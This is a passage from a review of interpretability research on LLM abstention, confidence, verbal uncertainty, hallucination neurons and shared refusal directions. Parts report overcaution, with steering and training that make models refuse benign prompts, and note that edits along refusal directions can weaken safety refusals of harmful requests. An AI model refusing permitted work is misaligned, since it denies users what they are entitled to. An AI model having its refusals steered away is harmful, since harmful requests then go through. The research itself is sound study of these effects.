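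Confidence might predict abstention only because it is related to something else, such as how hard the question is. The researchers therefore compared it with three other predictors, measuring fit with pseudo-R², which is 0 for a useless predictor and 1 for a perfect one. Confidence alone scored 0.106, compared with 0.019 for the difficulty score, 0.017 for a numerical summary of the question's meaning, and 0.005 for a score of how easily one can look up relevant information. When all four were included in one statistical model, the effect of confidence was about ten times that of any other predictor.

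The other predictors were rather weak, though. The look-up score measures how closely a question resembles the openings of Wikipedia articles, and the search found nothing for 32% of the questions. The summary of meaning kept only 23% of the variation between questions. Confidence clearly predicts abstention better than these measures do, but a better measure of topic or available knowledge might predict more. Even with every predictor included, pseudo-R² was only 0.139, so much of GPT-4o's abstention behavior is still unexplained.

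### Instructing the model to use a threshold

In Phase 4, the prompt told each model to rate its confidence privately, answer if the rating was above a given threshold, and otherwise choose an option for seeking advice. The threshold varied from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it abstained half the time was roughly

T = 1.80c − 97.6

with both quantities in percent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have T = c. At a confidence of 80%, GPT-4o instead had a T of about 46%, which means that it abstained on half of such questions even when told to answer at any confidence above 46%. At confidences below about 54%, T is negative. The fitted rule then has GPT-4o abstaining more often than not even at a stated threshold of zero. The other models were also too cautious at 80% confidence, with a T of 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek.

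The instructions greatly changed how often the models abstained, but they only slightly improved GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered, by about one point for each 10-point rise in the threshold.

Gemma largely ignored the original instruction, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases of the instruction and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Selecting a prompt this way is reasonable for studying how confidence and threshold combine once a model follows the instruction, but it also shows that whether Gemma applies a threshold can depend on the wording.

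Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the instructions changed the policy but not the underlying confidence. Their main evidence is that Phase 1 confidence predicted abstention at every threshold. But they measured Phase 1 confidence once, before any prompt mentioned a threshold, so the instructions could not have changed it. When they grouped questions by Phase 1 confidence, abstention varied with both confidence (a correlation of −0.69) and the stated threshold (0.63), but when they grouped them by confidence measured during Phase 4, it varied almost entirely with confidence (−0.91, against 0.11 for the threshold). They infer that Phase 4 confidence already reflects the decision to answer or abstain. This makes it a poor measure of the model's confidence before that decision, which also matters for the steering experiment.

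### Steering confidence in Gemma

To build a steering vector, the researchers recorded Gemma's residual stream at the last token of the Phase 2 prompt and gave each question a margin:

m = (confidence in the best answer) − (confidence in the abstain option)

They used only questions that Gemma had answered correctly, so that the vector would not just separate right answers from wrong ones. They selected 25 questions from those with the highest margins and 25 from those with the lowest, balanced for which option number Gemma had chosen. In the high group, confidence averaged 0.64 for the best answer and 0.12 for abstaining. In the low group, the averages were 0.29 and 0.27, so Gemma had come close to abstaining. The vector is the average state of the high group minus that of the low group.

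The researchers added or subtracted this vector at between 1.5% and 6% of the length of the residual stream. This is far gentler than Ferrando and colleagues' steering of Gemma 2, which was about twice the length of the stream. But a change that is small relative to the whole state can still be large along a single direction, so its small size doesn't guarantee that the edit stays within the natural range.

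On 500 new questions, the abstention rate fell from 66.5% with steering towards low confidence to 7.0% with steering towards high confidence. Without steering, it was about 28%. The table shows the results per hundred questions. Its middle row comes from the 1,000 questions in Phase 2.

| Steering | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards low confidence | about 20 | about 14 | 66.5 | about 60% |
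| None | 42 | 31 | 27 | 57% |
| Towards high confidence | about 50 | about 43 | 7 | about 54% |

Moving from the first row to the last adds about 30 right answers and 29 wrong ones. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives a score that rises only from about 6 to about 7, and Gemma scores slightly higher, about 10, with no steering at all. The vector strongly changes how often Gemma answers, but it does little to make Gemma pick the questions it would get right. Tripling the components identified by Nguyen and colleagues had much the same result.

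Steering could affect the choice to abstain in two ways. It could change Gemma's confidence, by moving probability from the abstain option to the answers, or it could change the policy, so that Gemma abstains more or less often at the same confidence. Kumaran and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect comes from each.

For the confidence route, they measured how much steering changed the margin m on each question. For the policy route, they fitted two curves relating confidence in the best answer to abstention, one with steering and one without, and took the difference between them at the model's confidence on each question. They calculated each route's contribution by multiplying steering's effect on that route's measure by the measure's effect on the log-odds of abstaining.

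| Route | Effect of steering on the measure | Effect of the measure on abstention | Contribution | Relative to the total effect of −0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.11 | −5.15 | −0.55 | 67% |
| Policy | −0.0038 | 56.6 | −0.22 | 26% |
| Neither | | | −0.32 | 39% |

The percentages add up to 132% because effects on log-odds from different logistic models are not strictly additive. The often quoted 67% for the confidence route is therefore not a share of a fixed whole. The confidence route accounts for about half of the three contributions combined.

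The analysis assumes that no unmeasured factor distorts the relationships, and that steering changes confidence before confidence changes the choice. The second assumption is much harder to defend. In support of the first, the researchers chose the steering strength themselves, so no hidden factor could have influenced it. They also compared each question with itself, steered and unsteered, and the share of steering's effect that passed through confidence stayed at about 70% when they controlled for question difficulty.

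### Does the vector encode confidence or the choice?

Gemma always gave its most probable response, so it abstained exactly when the abstain option was more probable than every answer, that is, when m was negative. The confidence route is measured by the change in m, but the sign of m is the choice itself, so m can't be an earlier step that leads to it. A vector that only raised the abstain option's score would lower m, increase abstention and appear to work through "confidence". The 67% is therefore weak evidence that Gemma uses a separate estimate of whether it is right.

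The steering vector has the same weakness, because the researchers ranked questions by m to build it. They argue that a steering vector should come from the setting where it is used, so that it captures the confidence that guides the decision. But their analysis of Phase 4 suggests that confidence measured while the model has the option to abstain can already reflect its decision about whether to do so.

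Some evidence suggests that the vector encodes more than the choice to abstain. Gemma had answered the questions in both groups, so the vector does not directly contrast answering with abstaining. The groups also differed in how settled the choice among the four answers was. Leaving out the abstain option, the best answer had about 73% of the remaining probability in the high group and 40% in the low group. The groups would not have to differ in this way if the vector encoded only the choice to abstain. Most likely it encodes both confidence in the answer and the choice to abstain, in unknown proportions.

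One way to avoid this problem is to build the vector before the model has the option to abstain. A follow-up paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), did this with Gemma 4 31B. The model answered questions under a prompt that did not mention abstaining, and Kumaran recorded its state just after each answer. He built one vector from the 100 questions with the highest stated confidence and the 100 with the lowest, and another in the same way from computed confidence. The vectors overlapped moderately, with cosines of 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers, so Kumaran removed from each the part it shared with the other.

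Kumaran then showed the model its answer and asked it to choose between giving that answer to a user and replying "I don't know". Steering towards low stated confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high stated confidence had a smaller effect in the other direction, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. The vector for computed confidence also changed abstention. These vectors cannot simply encode an abstain option, because there was none when Kumaran recorded the states. This experiment is therefore better evidence than the original one that confidence plays a causal role.

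But the follow-up also supports a subtler version of the objection. Just after the model answered, before any prompt had raised the possibility of withdrawing the answer, a probe on its state predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether it would later abstain. The AUROC for predicting the answer's correctness was only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the scores were 0.68 and 0.53. The directions for the two properties were almost exactly at right angles. Sorting questions by confidence just after the answer will therefore also partly sort them by whether the model will later abstain.

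### What stated confidence tracks

Kumaran and colleagues had also measured stated confidence in the original study. After Phase 1, they showed each model the question and its own answer, and had it choose one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The labels predicted correctness poorly, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for computed confidence. But in all four models, adding the labels to computed confidence improved predictions of abstention. Stated and computed confidence were only moderately correlated, at 0.32 to 0.43.

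The follow-up measured this contrast in eight models, including four that reason before answering. For each signal, Kumaran compared the AUROC for predicting whether the answer was correct with the AUROC for predicting whether the model would later keep or withdraw it. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, stated confidence predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16. For computed confidence, the average difference was close to zero.

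This difference could arise even if stated confidence were just an honest but noisy estimate of being right. If a model withdraws every answer it rates below 60%, for example, stated confidence predicts the choice perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, however badly it predicts correctness. Kumaran recognised this and ran a further test in the four models that do not reason first. The part of stated confidence that computed confidence could not account for still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but was at chance for correctness, with 0.49. If stated confidence were only a noisy copy of the evidence behind computed confidence, that part should have predicted neither.

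Kumaran concludes that a model's stated confidence mostly reflects its readiness to commit to an answer. It could also reflect a mistaken belief. A model that wrongly takes an answer to be correct would rate it highly and then keep it, and the rating would still be an estimate of correctness, though an inaccurate one. Kumaran accepts that an estimate need not be accurate to count as confidence, and the test does not separate these two readings. Under either reading, "almost certain" gives a user better evidence that the model will keep its answer than that the answer is right.

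The evidence for reasoning models is less complete. Their stated confidence also predicted the choice better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. But computed confidence is a poor comparison for these models, because their reasoning has usually made one option almost certain by the time they write the final answer. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than computed confidence did in four of the seven cases where both were available.

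Together, the two kinds of confidence don't capture all the information that predicts abstention. In Gemma 3 27B, the internal state just before the Phase 1 answer still predicted Phase 2 abstention with an AUROC of 0.77 after Kumaran and colleagues controlled for both. Question difficulty and topic explained little of this remaining predictive power, and the researchers do not settle what the extra information is.

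### How doubtful an answer sounds

Most users never ask a model to rate its confidence and judge an answer by how it sounds. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" is less convincing than "Bournemouth". In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) call the doubt an answer expresses "verbal uncertainty". They define it as one minus the probability a listener would give the claim after hearing the answer, and they measured it by having Llama 3.1 70B score how decisive each answer sounded.

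Researchers studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on three sets of short factual questions, TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA. The prompt asked the models to hedge if they were unsure. At each layer, the researchers averaged the model's internal states at the last token of the question, once for the questions with the most uncertain answers and once for those with the most certain answers. They subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction for uncertainty. From the middle layers onwards, the two groups separated clearly and the directions from the three datasets were similar. Adding the direction made answers sound more doubtful, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. A direction from TriviaQA also worked on the other two datasets.

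The same kind of judge selected the examples and scored the results, so the direction might have captured some other property that the judge responds to. Ji and colleagues therefore built a second version of the direction, using an unrelated model to compare answers with a list of typical expressions of doubt. This version had a similar effect.

It is less clear that the direction is mainly about hedging. The judge's instructions gave a decisiveness of zero, the maximum verbal uncertainty, to any answer that dodged the question. For the experiments on reducing hallucination, the uncertain group contained only answers with an uncertainty of at least 0.9, so most were probably abstentions. One of the paper's examples shows how close hedging and abstaining are. Llama correctly answers the Harlem when asked which river bounds Manhattan besides the Hudson and the East. With weak steering it says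 that it is uncertain but still names the Harlem, and with the strongest steering it says it cannot verify the name.

### When tone and uncertainty disagree

Ideally, a model would sound doubtful when its answers vary. Ji and colleagues compared verbal uncertainty with semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA. The average correlation was about 0.3 in each of the three smaller models and 0.60 in Llama 3.1 70B.

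Part of this mismatch is harmless. If a model declines to answer in all ten samples, the samples have the same meaning, so semantic entropy is zero while verbal uncertainty is at its maximum. Llama declined to answer 43% of the PopQA questions, which probably explains much of the near-zero correlation there. The mismatch is harmful when the samples disagree but each one sounds certain, because the user can't tell that the model is guessing.

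Semantic entropy and verbal uncertainty together can predict hallucinations better than semantic entropy alone, because high entropy may accompany either an abstention, which makes no false claim, or a confident guess, which is often false. Verbal uncertainty distinguishes the two. Adding it raised the AUROC in all nine combinations of model and dataset. For Llama, the gains were only 0.005 on TriviaQA and 0.007 on NQ-Open, but 0.045 on PopQA. The largest gain was for Qwen on PopQA, where the AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.75.

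That last gain is weak evidence for combining the measures, because verbal uncertainty alone scored 0.76. Ji and colleagues count an abstention as a case without hallucination, and Qwen abstained on 37% of the PopQA questions, so a score that only recognises abstentions gets many cases right without detecting any false answers. Like semantic entropy alone, the combination also misses errors that the model confidently repeats in every sample.

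### Making the model sound as unsure as it is

Ji and colleagues used the mismatch to decide how strongly to steer. On questions where they detected a likely hallucination, they added the verbal-uncertainty direction with a strength of

α = (semantic uncertainty) − (verbal uncertainty)

with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Negative values became zero and large ones stopped at a maximum set for each model. A model that already sounded as unsure as its samples suggested received no push.

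The next table averages results over the three datasets and includes the larger Llama model. A confident error is a wrong answer that sounds certain, as nearly all wrong answers did before steering. The figures for hedged errors come from subtracting confident errors from all wrong answers after steering.

| Model | Confident errors | Hedged errors after steering | Declined | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
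| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 3.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% | 48.5% → 46.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 6.3% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 45.3% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 8.5% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 3.5% | 6.1% → 10.1% | 64.1% → 62.9% |

Steering reduced the number of confident errors by about 30% on average, ranging from 21% in the larger Llama to 38% in Mistral. Every model also gave fewer right answers afterwards, so the steering did not correct errors on balance. In Llama 3.1 8B, confident errors fell by about 10 per hundred questions. Roughly 3 became hedged errors and 7 became abstentions, and the model gave 2 fewer right answers. In Qwen and the larger Llama, more of these errors became hedged errors than abstentions. A hedged error is still false, though a user is less likely to rely on it.

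The four models lost one right answer for every two to six wrong answers that became abstentions, whereas Gemma, steered from high to low confidence, lost right and wrong answers in almost equal numbers. The difference is probably because Ji and colleagues steered only where the samples disagreed. They used semantic entropy to choose the questions and the direction to change how the model responded.

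Mistakes in semantic entropy therefore make the model abstain too often. When asked which horse won the 2013 Grand National, Llama correctly named Auroras Encore in its sampled answers but gave different jockeys and finishing times. The method counted these answers as having different meanings, so the steered model declined to name the winner.

A control with random vectors in Llama 3.1 8B suggests that the verbal-uncertainty direction accounts for only part of the fall in confident errors. Random vectors of the same strength, applied on the same questions, lowered confident errors from 32.4% to 28.0% on average, while the direction lowered them to 22.3%. On TriviaQA, the random vectors achieved about three quarters of the direction's reduction. Disturbing the model at random on questions where its answers vary seems to remove some confident errors.

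The method also takes a lot of compute, because measuring semantic entropy requires sampling ten answers to every question. Ji and colleagues replaced both uncertainty measures with predictions from probes on the question's last token. Confident errors then fell only to 26.8% on average in Llama 3.1 8B, a relative reduction of 17% instead of 31%.

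## Whether all forms of declining share one direction

A model may decline because it lacks the knowledge, because the question is ambiguous, or because the request is harmful. If all three kinds of declining depend on one internal direction, an edit that makes a model guess less could also make it turn away harmless requests, and an edit that makes it decline fewer questions it can answer could weaken the refusals it learned in safety training.

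Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared the three reasons for declining, all of which they count as abstention. They built pairs of prompts that share a template and differ only in the slot that gives the model a reason to decline.

| Reason | The model should decline | The model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? |
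| Missing knowledge | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? | Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*? |
| Harm | a request for a tutorial on something harmful | a request for a tutorial on planning a week's meals |

The language model Kimi K3 made the pairs by taking prompts from existing datasets and replacing the phrase that mattered with one of the opposite kind. For each reason, Itai and colleagues defined the direction as the difference between the average last-token states for 64 prompts of each kind. They scaled it to length 1 and steered by adding m times this direction. A positive m should make the model decline more often, and a negative m less often.

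They used two measures on 128 further pairs for each reason. The abstention rate is the share of prompts in the "should decline" column that the model declines. The over-abstention rate is the same share for the "should answer" column. A good edit would raise the first and lower the second.

### Effects in two models

The main tests used Qwen3-4B, which reasons before it answers. With m at 16, steering in some of the middle layers raised the abstention rate for ambiguous questions and for questions about invented entities. The rate for harmful requests could not rise because the model already declined all of them. But steering also raised the over-abstention rate for all three reasons for declining. With m at −16, the abstention rate fell for all three.

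For example, when asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, the model normally answers 1940. In its reasoning, it wrongly credits Senator Robert Dole, who was a teenager that year. With the ambiguity direction added, it asks which bill the user means.

Random directions had no clear effect, though this control used only one run. The pattern across layers was almost the same when Itai and colleagues switched off the model's reasoning. In Llama-3.2-3B, the differences between averages were only about a tenth as long, so the researchers used values of m up to 8. The effects again grew with strength. The paper plots the rates for both models but doesn't tabulate them, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their size.

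### Why matched pairs gave stronger directions

For comparison, Itai and colleagues built directions from unrelated datasets, such as a set of questions about invented things and another about real ones. These directions had smaller effects for each of the three reasons for declining.

This makes sense because unrelated datasets also differ in irrelevant ways. For example, if two datasets differ by 3 units in the reason to decline and, at right angles to that, by 4 units in writing style, the difference between them has length 5. A push of 16 units along that difference moves the state only 9.6 units in the direction of the reason to decline and 12.8 units in the direction of style. If matched pairs cancel the difference in style, all 16 units are in the direction of the reason to decline.

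However, the test favoured the matched directions, because the test questions were also matched pairs from the same process. Itai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test other kinds of question. Matching also doesn't completely isolate missing knowledge, because *Starlight Reverie* and *Pride and Prejudice* differ in how familiar they are, as well as in whether the model can name an author.

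### What the cross-effects show

Steering with the direction for one reason to decline often changed how the model responded to prompts involving the other reasons. The knowledge and harm directions each affected both of the other kinds of prompt. The ambiguity direction affected questions about invented entities but not harmful requests.

Some of these cross-effects produced hallucinations. When asked who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, Qwen normally replies that it doesn't recall such a character. Subtracting the harm direction made it name an actress who does not exist. It also named the fantasy author Stephen R. Donaldson as the writer of the national anthem of Pineworth, an invented country, when the ambiguity direction was subtracted.

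Itai and colleagues conclude that the directions share a component. The cosines between the most effective directions were 0.190 for knowledge and harm, 0.163 for ambiguity and knowledge, and 0.092 for ambiguity and harm, which are angles of 79 to 85 degrees. The overlap is small but real, since the cosine between unrelated directions is typically about 0.02. It is unclear how much of the overlap concerns declining, because the paper reports no cosine with a direction for an unrelated property, such as formality.

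A small overlap could still matter, because a push of 16 along the harm direction moves the state about 3 units along the knowledge direction, and Itai and colleagues found noticeable effects even at low strengths. But cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't explain why pushing along the harm direction affects ambiguous questions while pushing along the ambiguity direction doesn't affect harmful requests.

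A simpler explanation is that later layers add up separate signals. Suppose the model declines when their sum exceeds 4, and that an ambiguous question contributes 5, an invented name 6 and a harmful request 12, each through its own signal. Lowering the ambiguity signal by 3 brings the totals for the three prompts to 2, 3 and 9. The model now answers the first two and still declines the third. This would happen even if the three signals' directions were at right angles. The cross-effects are therefore good evidence that the three reasons feed into a common decision, but weak evidence that they share a direction.

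### Studies that found more overlap

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a much larger overlap between declining for lack of knowledge and declining for safety. They wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts. For example, one set might contain requests for the phone numbers of a character in a novel, a resident of the user's building, the Library of Congress and the building's management office. A model should decline the first because the person doesn't exist and the second to protect the resident's privacy, and it should answer the other two.

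Each of the two directions is the average state for one kind of prompt that the model should decline, minus the average state for the matching kind of answerable prompt. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79 in six models. These were versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, each with and without extra training to decline.

Son and colleagues' results probably differ from Itai and colleagues' partly because the two groups chose prompts differently. Son and colleagues kept only sets in which all six models declined the first two prompts and answered the other two, so both of their directions compare prompts the models declined with prompts they answered. Itai and colleagues sorted prompts by what the model should do, even if it did something else.

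The answerable prompts may also have inflated the overlap. The instructions for writing both sets favoured public institutions, so both directions could partly represent "not about a public institution". Son and colleagues argue that shared wording can't explain their result, because the two kinds of answerable prompt resembled each other more than the two kinds that the models declined. But similar subjects in the answerable prompts would probably produce the same pattern.

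A probe trained to separate unsafe from safe requests also sorted the knowledge questions with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on the knowledge questions reached only 58% to 63% on the safety requests, where chance is 50%. The second probe may have learned to recognise invented names, which would not help it classify a request about a real neighbour.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of harmful, incomplete and unsupported requests, though none is specifically about missing facts. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between the directions for these categories were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to right angles. Yet steering along any of the 11 had much the same effect. Half the test prompts were harmful and half benign, and the researchers chose them so that the model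 initially declined half of each. After steering, it declined 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the benign ones.

At that strength the model declined almost everything, so differences between the directions could hardly show. The similar trade-off that Joad and colleagues report at lower strengths is more informative. One exception was an older Qwen model, where the direction for incomplete requests left both rates at about 50%.

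The choice of direction affected how the model declined more than whether it did. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while the one for requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human. Joad and colleagues also found that many categories shared a small core of SAE latents, and that other latents were specific to one or a few categories.

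### Neurons that predict false answers

A general tendency to comply could also connect the different forms of declining. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that predict hallucinations and claim to have found neurons behind such a tendency.

They sampled ten answers to each of many TriviaQA questions and kept 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. They then measured each MLP neuron's contribution at the answer tokens:

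contribution of neuron j = ‖output of neuron j‖ / ‖output of its whole sublayer‖

A linear classifier learned to predict hallucination from these contributions. Its training minimised the prediction error plus a penalty, λ Σ|θⱼ|, where θⱼ is the classifier's weight for neuron j. This penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues call the neurons with positive weights H-neurons. These neurons made up 0.001% to 0.035% of the neurons in six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

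The table gives the range of detection accuracy over the six models, with classifiers built on the same number of random neurons for comparison.

| Test questions | H-neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 70.1–83.6% | 56.1–68.4% |
| NQ-Open (web questions) | 63.3–71.5% | 53.0–59.7% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 66.0–75.5% | 52.8–66.9% |
| Invented entities | 43.1–96.7% | 50.6–80.9% |

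The H-neurons did better in every case except one. On invented entities in Llama 3.1 8B, they did worse than random neurons.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the H-neurons by factors from 0 to 3. They measured how often the models accepted false premises, followed misleading text in the prompt, gave up correct answers when a user objected, and complied with harmful requests. All four generally became more common as the factor increased. The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of the factor, raising it from 0 to 3 adds about 9 and 7 points, respectively. The increase was not always steady, and Gemma 3 4B gave in to objections more often at first and then less often as the factor rose further.

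They interpret this as over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. That interpretation seems too broad for the test with misleading text, where the prompt asked the model to answer from the text and doing so was arguably correct. The scaling tests also didn't include a comparison with random neurons, so some of the changes may come from disturbing the model in general rather than from scaling these particular neurons.

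### What survived the re-examination

In September 2026, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B (*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*). They used the same three sets of real questions but did not test over-compliance.

In Gemma, detection classifiers using four to nine neurons reached an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. Classifiers trained on one dataset also scored above chance on the others, with AUROCs of 0.626 to 0.868.

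It was much less clear that these particular neurons are special. Of the 22 selected across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one neuron the method left out. If two neurons carry nearly the same information, the classifier can do almost as well with either. The penalty can then lead it to keep only one, and a small change in the data may decide which.

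Cavus and colleagues measured the overlap between two selected sets A and B as

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons (J = 0.29), far more than chance would produce among 348,160 neurons. TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Repeating the selection on resampled TriviaQA data gave an average J of only 0.47, so the low overlap between datasets partly reflects an unstable selection method and not just differences between subjects.

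The intervention results are weak support for the selected neurons having a causal role. Silencing them lowered Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, while silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. In MedGemma, accuracy on BioASQ fell from 48.6% to 47.7%. Both falls were statistically significant, but we would expect silencing neurons that cause hallucinations to make a model more accurate. The scoring counts a refusal as incorrect, so the test cannot show whether the models gave more wrong answers or declined more often, as the over-compliance account predicts.

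Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found less transfer when the tasks differed more. They trained classifiers in five models on six tasks, including trivia, legal questions, moral judgement and finding flaws in code. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the task used for training and 0.563 on the others. Silencing the hallucination neurons changed the hallucination rate by only 0.19 percentage points, which was not significant. However, some of the tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of financial news, have little to do with hallucination in the usual sense.

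A few neurons can predict many false answers to factual questions, but other neurons can too, and the evidence that these few cause false answers is poor. So far, only Gao and colleagues' experiments support the claim about over-compliance.

### One output or one cause?

The overlap between forms of declining could arise in two ways. A model might detect ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm separately and pass all three signals to one output that makes it decline. Or a single factor, such as a weak tendency to comply, might cause every form of declining.

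It seems more likely that the reasons for declining are separate but lead to a shared output. Directions that contrast reasons for declining overlapped only slightly in Itai and colleagues' study, while directions that contrast declining with answering overlapped a great deal in Son and colleagues' study. Both results fit this explanation, although the two studies used different models and prompts. Haiku's "can't answer" features also fit it, because they receive input from several other groups of features.

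The common part also seems closely tied to wording. Son and colleagues found that, in the last layer of one Llama model, it promoted words such as "sorry" and "regret" and suppressed "yes" and "sure". Kazei used an SAE to break down a direction for declining in Qwen3-1.7B and found features for apologies, hedging, official language and the opening of a refusal.

Son and colleagues instead propose that a model first commits to declining and then specifies why. The two directions were most alike between a quarter and half of the way through the network, which supports this proposal because that is early for something that only affects wording. But a model needs some reason to decline before it can commit to declining, and the differences they found in the last layers may be about how to express that reason. They also measured these differences without correcting for the length of the states,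 which usually grows through the network, so part of the late increase may come from scale.

Gao and colleagues' scaling results do not favour a single cause either, because neurons that feed a shared output would also affect several kinds of response. Changing one reason for declining while leaving the output alone would be more informative. For example, researchers could intervene at an invented name to make it look familiar to the model, in a prompt that also contains a harmful request. If the reasons are separate, the model should still refuse the request.

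### Side effects of steering

If all forms of declining share an output, steering it will affect every one of them, whatever the developer intended. Itai and colleagues warn that an edit meant to reduce over-abstention may also weaken safety behaviour. A test that only counts false answers and needless abstentions on trivia questions would miss this. Steering can also cause excessive refusal. In Joad and colleagues' tests, it led to the refusal of nearly all benign prompts.

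Training can have similar side effects. When Son and colleagues trained models only on safety, abstention on TriviaQA rose from 17% to 32% in Llama, from 25% to 40% in Qwen and from 12% to 42% in Gemma. All three also gave fewer correct answers. Llama and Gemma also lost several points on a general knowledge test, so the training may simply have damaged them. But Qwen lost only 1.5 points. Training only on knowledge made Llama refuse 60% of safe prompts that sound dangerous, up from 26%. Qwen's rate also rose, while Gemma's fell from 83% to 69%.

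These side effects depend heavily on how developers train the model. Llama models trained on knowledge first and safety second refused only 15% of the safe prompts, even though they abstained on 30% of TriviaQA questions. With the order reversed, they refused 75% of the safe prompts and abstained on half of the trivia questions. The two kinds of declining therefore seem separable enough for training to change one without making the other much worse.

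## What steering and training on these signals do to error rates

A method can lower a model's hallucination rate by correcting some errors or only by making the model answer less often. Telling these apart requires counting right answers, wrong answers, justified abstentions and needless abstentions. An abstention is justified if the question has no answer or the model would have got it wrong, and needless if the model would have got it right.

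### Counting all four outcomes

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong, and abstains on the other 10, 5 of which it could have answered correctly. The table compares three made-up methods that each halve the number of wrong answers.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Justified abstentions | Needless abstentions | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50 | 40 | 5 | 5 | 56% |
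| A: withhold half the answers at random | 25 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 56% |
| B: withhold answers that a detector flags | 45 | 20 | 25 | 10 | 69% |
| C: correct half the wrong answers | 70 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 78% |

All three could be reported in an abstract as "a 50% reduction in hallucinations", even though Method A uses no information about which answers are wrong.

Methods that withhold answers can be compared by the number of right answers lost for each wrong answer avoided, which is 25/20 = 1.25 for A and 5/20 = 0.25 for B. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses L points, a method raises the score only when L is larger than this ratio. But when L is above 1.25, the original model's answers score below zero on average, so abstaining on every question would beat method A. Withholding answers at random is therefore never the best policy.

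Researchers have used internal signals to change error rates in three main ways. Constant steering applies the same push to every question. It is slightly more selective than method A, since the model first stops answering the questions on which it was already close to abstaining, but Kumaran and colleagues' steering of Gemma 3 still removed right and wrong answers in almost equal numbers. Gated steering applies the push only when a detector fires, or scales it by the detector's score. Training changes the weights, so the model behaves differently without a push.

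### Steering towards abstention

*Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) used gated steering on LLaVA 1.6, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. Its questions are unanswerable because the image doesn't support any answer, for example because the object they ask about is missing. The results therefore concern missing evidence more than missing knowledge.

To find suitable SAE latents, they took 5,000 answerable questions about photographs and made 20,000 unanswerable ones from them. They kept only the answerable questions that the model got right and the unanswerable ones on which it correctly chose the option "Unanswerable". They then selected three latents that were more active when the model abstained and three that were more active when it answered. The steering rule is

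x ← x + gα(v(abstain) − v(answer))

where each v is the sum of three latents' directions, α is the strength and g is the gate. The gate depends on u, the average activation of the three abstention latents at the end of the prompt:

g = 1/(1 + e^−((u − τ)/T))

τ is halfway between the average values of u for the two groups, and T is a quarter of the gap between those averages. This makes g 0.88 at the average for abstentions and 0.12 at the average for answers. The steering is strongest where the model already shows signs of abstaining, so it can do little for unanswerable questions where those signs are missing.

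The table gives results on UNK-VQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. The harmonic mean of two rates a and b is 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either rate is low. A logit bias adds a fixed amount to the score of the option "Unanswerable". Dense steering uses ordinary directions in the residual stream instead of SAE latents. The row for random abstention is calculated from the unmodified model's figures, assuming that 16% of its answers become abstentions at random.

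| Method | Right on answerable questions | Abstains on unanswerable questions | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2 |
| Prompt that encourages abstaining | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5 |
| Random abstention | 31.5% | 43.9% | 36.7 |
| Logit bias of 1 | 31.2% | 43.3% | 36.3 |
| Logit bias of 2 | 29.4% | 53.8% | 38.0 |
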